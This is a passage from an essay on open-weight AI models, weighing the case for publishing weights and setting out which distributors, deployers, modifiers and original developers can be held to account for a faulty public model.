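The strongest argument for publishing weights is that it keeps any single company or government from controlling the output of everyone's model. A school in Taiwan can use a version of R1 that doesn't give Beijing's account of the island. A museum can train a model to give long answers about John Brown. Admirers of the gunman can also train a model to write praise of him, but they could already write that praise themselves.

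That risk seems reasonable to accept for offensive opinions, which people can rebut. It is much harder to accept for a model that could help a small group cause a pandemic, because rebuttal can't prevent that harm. A government could require a license before anyone publishes such a model, subject to the limits on prior restraint.

### Who can still be held to account

Someone who objects to a public model may have to complain to several people, because each controls something different.

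| Who | What they control | What a complainant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The website that distributes the weights | Its own page and files | Removal, or a warning with a link to a corrected version |
| A deployer: a company that runs the model for its users | The version, system prompt and filters | A correction to the service |
| A modifier: someone who retrains, merges or compresses the model | The new version and its description | A list of changes, test results and a repaired version |
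| The original developer | The decision to publish, and any successor | A public notice of the fault and a better successor |

The deployer is probably the most useful of these to the roofer. If a home-repair website runs a public model that generates text accusing him of murder, the website's operator can block the accusation or switch models, no matter who trained the weights. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible as the operator of Grok's account. That reasoning might extend to a website that publishes output from someone else's model, although the court didn't have to decide that.

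People who modify a model are harder to reach if they publish anonymously. A company such as Perplexity can at least test the version it serves and disclose where its training answers came from.

Distributors may also face legal pressure. IEEE Spectrum suggests that some companies may be breaking the law by hosting synthetic child abuse material. For less extreme faults, a warning may do more good than removal. Hugging Face already links many models to the versions made from them. If Perplexity reported a fault in R1 1776, the site could show a notice on all 12 compressed versions it lists. The notices would not reach private copies or versions whose makers hide which model they used.

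Nobody can supervise a person who runs a model alone at home, at least until he posts its answers somewhere that has moderators.

The original developer should keep a withdrawn model's page online even if it deletes the files. The page should describe the fault and link to the successor. When Runway's page disappeared, people looking for Stable Diffusion 1.5 got an error message and then directions to a copy.
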